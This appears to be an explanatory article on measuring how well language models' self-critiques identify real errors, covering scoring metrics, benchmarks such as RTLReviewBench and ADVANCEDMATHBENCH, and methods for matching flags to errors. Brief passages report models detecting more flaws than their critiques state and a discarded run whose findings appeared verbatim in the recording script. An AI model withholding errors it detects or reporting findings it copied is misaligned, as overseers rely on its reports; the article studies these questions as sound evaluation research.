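# Ground-truth calibration in language model self-critique

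## What it means for a self-critique to be right

A self-critique is a language model's review of its own answer. Language models make mistakes in arithmetic, logic and facts, and self-critique is one of the cheapest ways to look for them because it doesn't require a second model or a human expert. A critique may identify the mistakes in an answer, but it may also miss them, object to things that are fine, or give a warning too general to act on.

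*Ground-truth calibration* is how closely the errors listed in a critique match the errors in the answer. The *ground truth* is the list of real errors, which someone has to compile without relying on the critique.

### From question to critique

A model answers a question, then receives a further prompt containing that answer and a request to review it. The model replies with a verdict (right or wrong), a list of objections, or both. Many systems then have the model rewrite the answer based on the review.

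*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) prints one complete run of this procedure with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the school word problem it uses, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people and each bag costs 2 dollars, so the bags cost 16 × 0.75 × 2 = 24 dollars. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives 18 dollars. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it replied that it had been wrong to state that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest. It then recalculated and got 24.

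Huang and colleagues present this as a successful self-correction. The final number is right, but the critique faults a premise of the question, which GPT-3.5 had copied correctly, and never mentions the double counting. An improved answer is therefore weak evidence that the critique behind it was right.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

The gift-bag case can be split into parts because "self-correction" covers several abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines three of them. *Detection* is judging whether a solution is correct. *Localization* is identifying the step where the first error occurs. *Correction* is producing a new solution with the right final answer.

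Li tested three older models on their own wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong (82%) but corrected only 45 (27%). Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 (10%) but corrected 43 (29%). It could correct more errors than it recognised because a prompt that asks for a corrected solution makes the model work through the problem again, and the second attempt is sometimes right whether or not the model has noticed an error. The 82% doesn't by itself show that GPT-3.5 can tell wrong solutions from right ones, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

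Pointing a model to a suspected error can hurt as well as help. When Li gave each model its own guess at the faulty step, GPT-3.5's corrections fell from 45 to 26 and Haiku's from 43 to 19, presumably because many of the guesses were wrong. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but in the results table DeepSeek, the third, rose from 5 to 8 corrections out of 30. More accurate locations do seem to help, though only modestly in one later test. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model corrected 16.9% of its mistakes when told only that its answer was wrong, and 19.9% when a separate detector also marked the suspect passages.

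Having the right answer is also not enough to locate an error. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar gave models the reference solution alongside a student's faulty one, and the models still struggled to find the first wrong step. *FoE* (2026) describes a "fake correction" in reasoning models' own traces, where the model rewords a step and then continues with the original faulty logic.

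### Scoring a critique

To score what a critique names, it helps to break the critique into *flags*, each claiming that a particular thing in the answer is wrong. A *grounded flag* names a real error. An *invented flag* names an error that does not exist. A flag is still invented if the answer is wrong for some other reason, as with GPT-3.5's complaint about the 0.75 bags. A *vague flag* is a warning too general to match to a particular error.

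Two ratios then describe how well the flags fit the errors in an answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{grounded flags}}{\text{all flags}} \qquad\qquad \text{hit rate over errors} = \frac{\text{real errors flagged}}{\text{all real errors}}$$

Suppose a model works out the cost of a school trip in 12 steps. At step 4 it multiplies 17 by 6 and writes 112 instead of 102. At step 9 it adds a discount that it should subtract. The other ten steps contain no new mistakes, though some of them use a wrong figure from an earlier step. The final total is wrong. Here are four critiques the model might write.

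| Critique | What it flags | Verdict on the answer | Precision | Hit rate over errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steps 4 and 9 | "Wrong" (correct) | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
| B | Steps 2, 4 and 11 | "Wrong" (correct) | 1/3 = 33% | 1/2 = 50% |
| C | "There may be arithmetic slips" | None | Undefined (0/0) | 0/2 = 0% |
| D | Step 7 | "Wrong" (correct) | 0/1 = 0% | 0/2 = 0% |

A scorer who looks only at verdicts gives A, B and D full marks. But D identifies neither error, and somebody who trusted it would rework a sound step. B is somewhat useful, but it misses one error and leads to two wasted checks.

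C is hard to score. It is true, since step 4 contains an arithmetic slip, but it would also fit almost any long calculation. Its precision is undefined if the scorer excludes vague flags, and zero if the scorer counts them as failed. If the scorer reads C as rejecting the answer, its verdict is correct, like those of the other three. Evaluators need to choose a scoring rule before comparing models, because a model that hedges a lot can score very differently under different rules.

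Some graders give partial credit. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice flaws in what a user gives them, rather than in their own answers. It awards a diagnosis 2 points if it pinpoints the defect, 1 if it is relevant but misses the root cause, and 0 if it is unrelated. If D had objected to the inherited figure in step 7, it might have earned 1 point.

Many studies record only verdicts. In these studies, the hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the model rejects, and precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the model rejects. Measuring it requires correct answers, so the school-trip answer, which is wrong, can't be used. Without the false-alarm rate, researchers can't separate a reviewer's ability to distinguish between right and wrong answers (its sensitivity) from its readiness to object (its threshold).

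Precision also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, the hit rate is $H$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{wH}{wH + (1-w)F}.$$

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models judge their own answers. Overall, the models rejected 75.7% of their wrong answers (the hit rate) and 25.1% of their correct ones (the false-alarm rate). At these rates, about 75% of rejections are justified if half of the answers are wrong, but only about 25% are justified if one answer in ten is wrong, even though the reviewer is equally good in both cases.

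### Two senses of calibration

In most writing on machine learning, "calibration" means *confidence calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model is well calibrated, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Ground-truth calibration instead compares a critique's flags with the real errors. It is perfect when precision and the hit rate over errors are both 100%, as they are for critique A.

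A model can have well-calibrated confidence without flagging the right steps, and it can flag the right steps with poorly calibrated confidence. Suppose many 12-step answers each contain errors at two steps. One model picks a step at random in each answer and reports 17% confidence that it is wrong. The model is well calibrated, since about 17% of its flags are correct, but random flags don't help a user find the errors. Another model flags exactly the two faulty steps in every answer but reports only 50% confidence in each flag. Its confidence is far too low, and a user who relied on it would doubt correct flags.

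*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own errors with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that the explanations can be inconsistent with both. Evaluators therefore need to check the error a critique names, even when the model's confidence score is good.

### Why a named error is worth having

Naming a specific error helps an overseer, meaning whoever must decide whether to accept a model's work, because checking an error is often easier than finding one. In the logic problem 3-SAT, for example, a solution is a set of true-or-false values that satisfies every clause of a long formula. Someone who suspects a proposed solution may have to go through all the clauses, but someone told that a particular clause fails can confirm it by looking up three values. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*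 (2026) defines a critique as a claim paired with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that is enough for a verifier to evaluate the claim. In meta-verification, a second model does this checking, and developers can reward a critic in training for naming errors that pass. Checking is not always easier, since checking an objection to a climate plan may require answering economic questions as hard as the plan itself.

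That last example comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study that shaped much of the later research. They trained models on human examples to summarise passages and criticise summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found 45% of the flaws that other people had planted in summaries they wrote to be misleading, while people without critiques found 27%. When models critiqued their own summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques than smaller ones, even though the larger models' summaries were harder to fault.

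Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model points out all the flaws it can detect. They chose between two of the model's answers in two ways. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer has flaws. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a human judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less damaging critique won. If the first method picks better answers, the model can apparently detect more flaws than it articulates. They found this *discriminator-critique gap* for summaries and 3-SAT, but the critique method picked better answers for addition and a reading-comprehension test. The gap on summaries did not shrink as models grew.

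The gap is a rough measure, as the paper explains. Humans check the critiques, so a model can benefit from low-confidence guesses. The yes-or-no judgement may be based on something like writing style rather than a particular flaw. Still, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar observation. Experimenters inserted the error "3+4=6" into a model's reasoning. The written reasoning reached the wrong total of 20 dollars, but the model then gave the correct final answer, 18, without mentioning an error.

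### What the early studies found

Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on a test of common sense. GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the maths. Earlier papers had reported gains, but their experimenters had stopped revision once an answer matched the answer key, so no correct answer could be made wrong. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the maths problems. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) reported more mixed results on the same problems. Without tools, self-review lowered one OpenAI model's accuracy from 70.1% to 68.3% and raised another's from 72.5% to 77.0%. Both improved when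 they could run the calculations with a code interpreter.

All of these figures are final accuracies, which, as the gift bags show, reveal little about the critique. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured the critique more directly by testing whether models could find mistakes separately from whether they could fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, and each solution was labelled with the location of its first logical mistake, if it had one. People labelled the solutions for four of the five tasks and agreed with one another almost perfectly. The best reviewer, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of PaLM 2's solutions. PaLM 2 did so for at most 24.7% of its own solutions, though the researchers warn that the way they selected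 the solutions probably biases that number.

Critique D has real counterparts in these data. On the word-sorting task, GPT-4's verdicts scored 85 on weighted F1, a combined measure on which a reviewer that rejected everything would score 78, but GPT-4 gave the right location only 44% of the time. The term "correct answer" also needs defining. In the logical-deduction task, 45 of the 300 solutions reached the right result, but 294 of the 300 contained a mistake, so at least 39 solutions reached the right result through faulty steps. An objection to one of those solutions would be a false alarm if judged by the final answer, but a hit if judged by the steps.

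To test correction, Tyen and colleagues took PaLM 2 back to its first labelled mistake and had it continue from there with a different step. This repaired 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, while starting again from a randomly chosen step repaired 5% to 22%. On four of the five tasks, roughly half of the repair came just from trying again, so the phrase "can correct them" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result.

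Newer results complicate both negative findings. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that a second look without outside feedback raised accuracy on every benchmark they tried when they pooled results from their five models. It also removed about 66% of the initial errors on Boolean satisfiability problems like 3-SAT. The blanket claim that models cannot self-correct therefore no longer holds. But the models in the satisfiability test revised their answers without first writing a critique, so the gain doesn't show whether they could have named their errors. Samanta and colleagues asked models to locate the first error in their own reasoning. When the models wrote that reasoning as separate steps, 36% to 90% of their guesses, depending on the model, fell on or before the first error, compared with 17% to 67% for ordinary running text.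 Three Claude models set the reference location by vote and were unanimous in 68% of cases.

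## Establishing the real errors and matching flags to them

Scoring a critique requires knowing where the real errors are, and that knowledge is often unreliable. To test critiques, an evaluator obtains a set of answers, establishes their errors without using the critiques, collects the critiques, and matches each flag to a real error or to none. A mistake at any step can look like a mistake by the reviewer.

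Two benchmarks document these steps in detail. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests whether models can tell correct hardware designs from buggy ones, using a circuit simulator to decide which is which. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts annotated 888 model-written proofs for a part of the benchmark called VerifierBench. Both measure how well models critique work they are given, and the results may not hold when a model reviews its own answers.

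### Obtaining the answers

An evaluator can insert an error into a sound answer or look for errors that a model made on its own. Inserting errors takes less work because the evaluator already knows where they are. But inserted errors may be easier to spot, and *RTLReviewBench* allows a direct comparison of the two kinds.

It uses register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how a digital circuit moves and transforms data. Each of its 114 pairs has a correct module and a buggy one with the same specification, inputs and outputs. The buggy module is a failed attempt by one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models in 97 pairs, and engineers wrote the fault by hand in the other 17. The correct module is a *clean control*, a matched answer without the error, used to test whether a reviewer objects anyway.

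Forty-two of the designs also had a version with a small inserted bug, such as a flipped comparison. Twelve models judged both versions, giving 504 judgements of each kind. The models missed 28 of the real bugs and 9 of the inserted ones, but rejected the correct module about equally often (22% and 21%). Mahmud suggests this is because a flipped comparison changes one visible token, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. The sample of designs is small, and no single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two conditions after Mahmud corrected for the number of tests, but ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than inserted ones.

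Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found a much wider gap in Python code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short problems. Dong counted a program as defective if it passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed a hidden set, and 110 programs qualified. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, read each of these programs eight times and flagged 33 of the 110. On a separate set of programs with injected defects, it flagged 90 of 92. Injection can't explain the whole gap, because the two sets share no problems and the programs with natural defects had already passed a round of tests.

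Making inserted errors realistic is hard. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models prompted to insert realistic mistakes often announced the mistake or made an implausible one. How plausible an error looks is also a poor test of how realistic it is. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators rated model-written bugs as more plausible than real students' errors (4.27 against 3.78). The students' errors were messier, and the model-written bugs apparently scored higher because each had one clean, recognisable cause.

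The errors that matter for self-critique are *on-policy errors*, which the model made itself. An inserted error didn't come from the model's reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning that produced a mistake also stops the model from seeing it.

The choice of answers also affects the scores. Kong and colleagues ran a verifier model several times on each candidate proof and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. These proofs make an informative test, but the hit rate on them doesn't measure how often the reviewer would catch errors in ordinary output.

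### Running the code

When the answer is a program, a computer can check it. Mahmud ran each module against a testbench, which feeds in signals and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A pair of modules qualified only if the correct one passed and the buggy one failed. This check is objective, but the test can be faulty, too narrow, or enforce an unwritten requirement.

The set originally had 120 pairs. After running the models, Mahmud inspected the pairs whose outputs rarely differed and found six "buggy" modules with nothing wrong in their logic. Three contained an explicit delay, so their output reached the testbench late. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation, because of how the simulator or the reference set the initial values. All 12 models had accepted one of these modules, and under the answer key those acceptances counted as 12 missed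 bugs.

The six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 misses in the full set. They also made most models appear to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned code generator. Without the three delay cases, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs.

Mahmud removed the six pairs and based the main results on the other 114. One of the 114 has the opposite problem. All 12 models rejected its supposedly correct module, which passes the testbench but departs from the specification's table of required outputs in one cell. These 12 rejections count as false alarms under the answer key, although the models had found a real discrepancy.

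Dong's hidden tests raise a related difficulty. Three families of models, with 20 readings between them, never flagged 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the written specification left open what the program should do on the failing input. A reviewer who sees only the specification can hardly identify such an error. The figure of 44 is uncertain, however, because both raters were models, one of them the AI agent that ran the study, and an earlier classification under different rules had attributed 46 of the 57 to edge cases that the visible tests didn't cover.

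Automatic checks can also confirm that documents agree with one another without confirming that they are true. Dong built 74 faulty scientific reports from working programs. A check that traced each number to its source file flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in every file. A reviewing model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code, although two of its objections rested on wrong calculations. Rerunning the programs and comparing the outputs caught all but four faults, whose altered values were so close to zero that they fell within the comparison's tolerance.

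Even a perfect test usually shows only that a program is wrong, not which line is at fault or why. That is enough to score a verdict, but someone has to diagnose the failure before scoring a flag.

### Expert annotation

A proof written in ordinary language can't be checked by running it, so Kong and colleagues relied on experts with PhD-level training in mathematics. Each proof came in numbered steps. The experts wrote an analysis of it, identified the first *fatal error*, which breaks the argument as a whole, and listed any earlier *recoverable errors*, which a small correction would fix. If they had labelled only the first error, as Tyen and colleagues did, they would often have recorded a slip of notation and missed the fatal error.

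One of the proofs is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this omission as a fatal error at step 9. They also marked a recoverable error at step 5, where the proof mixes up two sign conventions.

An expert key doesn't have to list errors after the first fatal one, so it can't be used to count every error in a long proof. The experts also saw models' assessments of each proof. They were told not to trust these, but the assessments may still have drawn their attention to some steps and away from others.

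Deciding what counts as an error is harder. Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh had rejected a valid proof, and attributed 94 to excessive strictness. The model had objected to conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant choices of notation. A stricter annotator might have counted some of these as real errors.

### A counterexample supplied with the flag

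An evaluator who doesn't compile a list of errors in advance can instead require the reviewer to support each flag with evidence that someone else can check. Under the auditing instructions in *TestJack* (2026), a finding needs a runnable test that fails on the code under review, and without one it counts only as an informational note.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) contains a good argument for such a rule. More than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a claim that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security hole, even though some of them had been instructed to refute it. A single experiment showed that the hole did not exist, so the agents' agreement had been very weak evidence.

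The evidence also needs checking, because a model may invent a test's output or trigger a fault only under conditions that no user would meet. In *AnyPoC* (2026), a checker works out what a real failure should look like, reruns the test and looks for that signal. Asking the model for more tests does not replace this check. Dong kept a failing test only when further tests from the same model also failed, but 12% to 15% of the remaining failures, depending on the rule, still came from incorrect tests.

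In mathematics, the evidence may be a counterexample to a conjecture. Under the reviewer's instructions in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), the verdict can be verified, invalid or inconclusive, and a flaw in the derivation doesn't make the counterexample invalid. Similarly, a model's critique can point to a real error even if it explains the error badly.

Witnesses can show that a flag is grounded but not how many errors went unflagged, so they help with measuring precision but not the hit rate. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* examined pairs of answers to the same mathematical question where no critic had proved either answer wrong. According to a classifier model, the two answers contradicted each other in 160 of the 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong. The true number of undetected errors could be higher, since two wrong answers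 can agree.

Some errors also can't be demonstrated with a short piece of evidence. For example, a proof may skip so much that nobody can tell whether it works. The same benchmark handles this with a separate "obscurity" claim, where the critic identifies the gap that prevents checking. Human adjudicators spent about 90 hours on the disputes that the judge models couldn't settle unanimously, and they could also leave a claim unresolved.

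### Collecting the critiques

In *RTLReviewBench* the reviewer sees the specification and only one version of each module, and can't run anything. Mahmud removed file names and comments that might give away the answer. The reviewer returns a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason. The table gives results for six of the 12 models. Its last column comes from a later audit of the reasons.

| Reviewer | Buggy modules missed | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules rejected for the real defect |
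|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so a test without clean controls would have made them look almost equally good. Their false-alarm rates ranged from about 2% to 59%. Together, the 12 models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes: the reviewer misapplied a rule of the Verilog hardware language, invented a requirement that wasn't in the specification, or treated a legal construct as forbidden.

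The order of the verdict and the reason in the reply made a large difference. Mahmud's default format put the verdict first. In 15 responses, the reasoning that followed reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, labeled a module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that it was buggy.

Mahmud then asked for the reason before the verdict and added an instruction to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points for three models that had been giving short answers, but changed little for models that already reasoned at length. For those three models, changing the order alone added 8 points on average. The tracing instruction alone, with the verdict still first, lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

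GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a higher threshold for objecting rather than better judgement (sensitivity).

The number of reviews also matters. In Dong's study, one reading by GPT-5.6-terra flagged 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight readings together flagged 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs at least once. Mahmud instead took a majority vote over five samples, and accuracy barely changed because the model gave the same verdict all five times on more than 90% of modules.

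An evaluator also has to decide which remarks count as flags, and that decision can change which reviewer ranks higher. Dong's reviewers graded each finding as blocking or advisory. If only blocking findings count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 4 of the 110 defective programs in eight readings, and GPT-5.6-terra caught 33. If every finding counts, Sonnet caught 59.1% of the defective programs and GPT-5.6-terra caught 34.5%, but Sonnet also flagged more of the correct programs, 34.0% against 19.3%.

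Some failures at this stage are more ordinary. In one of Dong's experiments, the reviewers read the wrong program 384 times. The automated safeguards missed the error because they tested only whether every condition used the same program, and all of them used the same wrong one.

### Matching each flag to an error

Once the evaluator has a list of errors and a set of critiques, they have to decide which flags identify which errors. For code review, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts a flag as a match if it names the same file as the error, falls within five lines of it and describes a compatible type of problem. This rule settles about 70% of cases. A model judges the rest and can award half a match.

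Kong and colleagues are stricter about content. To count, a flag must point to the same step the experts did, give materially the same reason, and be supported by the text of the proof. The model gpt-oss-120b applies these rules by comparing each critique with the expert annotation. Its judgments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

They score every critique in two ways. The first counts only the verdict. The second gives full credit if the verdict is right and the critique identifies all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds minor false complaints, 0.5 if the verdict is right but the reasons poorly match the real errors, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. In the proof about the circle, a reviewer that flagged only the sign convention would get full marks under the first method and 0.5 under the second. A reviewer that flagged only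 the missing existence argument would get 0.75 under the second.

| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, verdict plus reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

On invalid proofs, the average score across all 11 models fell by 12.3 points when the scoring counted reasons as well as verdicts. The drop comes entirely from proofs that the models correctly rejected for wrong or incomplete reasons, because wrongly accepting an invalid proof scores zero either way.

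The gap does not, however, equal the percentage of such verdicts. GPT-5.5-xhigh lost 18.2 points. If the whole loss came from poorly matched reasons, which lose half a point each, about half of its correct rejections had them. If it all came from lesser omissions, which lose a quarter point each, nearly every rejection had one. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Even the stricter score is lenient, because a rejection based on an entirely invented flag keeps half its credit.

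Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 2.9 points. It accepted most invalid proofs, but when it objected, its reason was usually correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about half of the invalid proofs, even though it missed just one bug in 114 hardware modules. Whether a model objects too much or too little evidently depends on the task and instructions as well as the model.

On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used for both writing and reviewing proofs, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). But the correlation between proof writing and overall reviewing accuracy was only 0.21, partly because some models that were good at writing proofs rejected too many valid ones.

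Mahmud checked reasons separately from verdicts by auditing all 1,309 correct rejections of buggy modules. Two judge models saw the specification, both versions of the module and the simulator's output, but not the reviewer's name. They labelled each reason as grounded, spurious (an invented flag) or vague, and a third model broke ties. Of the reasons, 1,234 (94%) were grounded, 50 were spurious, 23 were vague and 2 were unresolved. A human check confirmed that 48 of the 50 reasons labelled spurious were invented.

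In one of these cases, the specification required a circuit to change only on the clock signal, but the module could also reset at other times. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but they flagged a legal way of assigning an output and didn't mention the reset.

The 94% covers only buggy modules that the reviewers rejected. The reviewers also rejected 325 correct modules, and none of those flags was grounded according to the answer key. Including them lowers the precision to 1,234 out of 1,634, or about 76%, on a set where half the modules are buggy.

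Dong's reviewer did worse at naming errors, though on a much smaller sample. In the one reading whose full text was available, GPT-5.6-terra made findings on 9 of the 110 defective programs and described the actual failure in 5 to 7 of those 9. The count is a range because the two raters disagreed.

### Flags that resist matching

A single flag may cover two errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) matches each flag to at most one error and credits each error only once. This prevents a reviewer from getting credit for several errors with one broad remark, but it also gives only one credit to a flag that correctly names two errors. Splitting critiques into single claims before matching avoids most of this problem. Repeated flags for the same error also need a rule, because the repeats could otherwise count as false positives and lower the reviewer's precision.

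A flag may also point to a symptom instead of its cause. In the school-trip example, step 7 inherits a wrong figure from step 4, so a critic who objects to step 7 has noticed a real problem. The flag fails under Kong and colleagues' rules because it names the wrong step, but Mahmud's judges could accept a flag that only partly identified the defect. Neither choice is obviously right, because a person could trace the bad figure back to step 4, while a model told to rewrite step 7 might leave step 4 uncorrected. Counting such flags separately is safest.

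Many complaints are true but trivial. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave code-review systems changes to real software, each with one known defect. It counted a comment as a "bug hit" if it found that defect and as a "valid suggestion" if it was useful in some other way. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A single score for useful comments would have hidden how many defects it missed.

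A serious bug that isn't on the answer key also counts as a valid suggestion, though it is very different from the other comments in that category. Other scoring rules are harsher. Song, for example, planted five errors in each document and matched the reviewers' findings only against those, so a reviewer that found a genuine sixth error would lose precision.

Dong examined flags on supposedly clean material to find out how often this happens. GPT-5.6-terra flagged 12 of 74 scientific reports that Dong had built to be correct, and 8 of the 12 flags were right. One recurring complaint was that inputs described in a report as coming from a file were written into the code.

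The result for ordinary Python was less clear. The same model flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed every hidden test. Eleven of the flags included usable input, and Dong ran those programs on it. Two gave a different output from the reference solution, and nine gave the same output. At least some apparent false alarms may therefore have been real errors, but the sample is too small to estimate how many.

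Human judges don't fully agree on these questions. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers label 60 review comments, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Model judges also differ systematically. Given the same comments, GPT-5.4 gave higher usefulness scores than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash for all nine systems. The judges agreed on the direction of most differences between systems, so comparisons under a single judge are more reliable than absolute scores.

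Mahmud found that judges also favour explanations from their own model family. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this, with Sonnet's ratings up to 9 points higher. The two judges agreed on 93% of items, but they would have agreed on most items anyway because nearly all the reasons were grounded. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54.

### What a self-critique version would need

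Part of Dong's study comes close to self-critique, because Claude Haiku 4.5 also reviewed programs it had written. Over eight readings, it flagged about 17% of its defective Python programs, while GPT-5.6-terra flagged 30%. On scientific code, when the task named the exact step to review, Haiku flagged about 26% of its defective programs and 18% of its correct ones, only slightly better than chance. GPT-5.6-terra flagged 73% of the same defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. This comparison can't establish that Haiku is worse at finding its own errors than other models' errors, since it may be a weaker reviewer in general.

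Song's experiment has the opposite limitation in that Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed documents it had apparently written itself but the errors were planted. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and hit rate, were nearly identical whether it reviewed the documents in the same conversation (27.1%) or in a new one (28.6%). Song also had to discard one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had recorded them.

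Testing self-critique with either benchmark would require each model to write its own answers and someone to establish the errors in each new set. That would take a lot of work, especially for strong models. Dong needed 1,080 attempts to get 110 usable errors from Haiku, and a model that programs better would make fewer errors in the same number of attempts.

The clean controls should be correct answers by the same model, ideally to the same questions. *RTLReviewBench* uses reference modules from existing collections. If a self-critique test did the same, the model might judge by style, accepting its own answers and rejecting the references regardless of correctness.

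At least one other model of similar ability should also review each answer. If the author misses an error that comparable reviewers catch, it may have a blind spot for its own work. If they all miss it, the error may be hard to see, or the specification may not settle whether it is an error. The model that matches flags to errors should come from a different family than the author. Otherwise, a mistake they share could pass through the writing, the review and the scoring.

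## Telling recognition from luck, hedging and blanket suspicion

A critique can be marked correct even if the model never recognised the error. A model that flags many steps will sometimes flag a wrong one by luck. It may also hedge with a warning so broad that it fits almost any answer, or reject nearly everything. These explanations predict different behaviour on other answers, so an evaluator can test for each.

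### Luck

Suppose an answer has $m$ steps, $e$ of them contain errors, and a model flags $k$ different steps at random. It can choose its flags in $\binom{m}{k}$ ways, and $\binom{m-e}{k}$ of those miss every error. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-e}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

In the school-trip example, critique B flagged 3 of the 12 steps and caught one of the two errors. There are 220 ways to choose 3 steps from 12, and 120 of them avoid both errors. Three random flags would therefore catch at least one error about 45% of the time (100 in 220), so B's result is weak evidence of recognition. Critique A's result is much harder to attribute to luck, because it flagged only two steps and both were errors. Only one of the 66 possible pairs contains both errors, so two random flags would match this result 1.5% of the time.

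More answers make the test stronger. A reviewer that placed three random flags in each of 20 answers like this one would score a hit in about nine. The chance of it scoring hits in 16 or more is below 0.2%. If the answers differ in length or number of errors, an evaluator can calculate the chance of a lucky hit in each answer and add these up to get the number of hits expected from luck.

The result depends on what counts as a hit. Suppose four other steps in the school-trip answer use a wrong figure from an earlier step, and the scorer counts flags on those steps as hits too. Then $e$ is 6 instead of 2, and three random flags include at least one hit 91% of the time.

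This matters for *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where a teacher model listed the errors in a smaller model's wrong maths solutions. A third model, which had the reference answer, judged 73% to 81% of the teacher's flags valid. The share stayed high on solutions from which the teacher almost never reached the right answer. But a flag counted as valid if it named a new error, an error inherited from an earlier one, or a restatement of an earlier one. In a solution that went wrong early, many paragraphs might qualify, so a random flag could also have a good chance of being valid.

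Random flagging is also an easy baseline to beat. Errors tend to cluster in the harder steps, so a model that always flags the longest calculation could beat the formula without checking anything. A tougher baseline scores the step numbers the model flagged in one answer against the errors in another answer of similar length. If they match nearly as well there, the hits came from a habit of flagging steps in certain positions.

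### Hedging

The *likelihood ratio* shows why a warning like critique C, "There may be arithmetic slips", is of so little use. It measures how much a flag tells the reader:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{no error})}.$$

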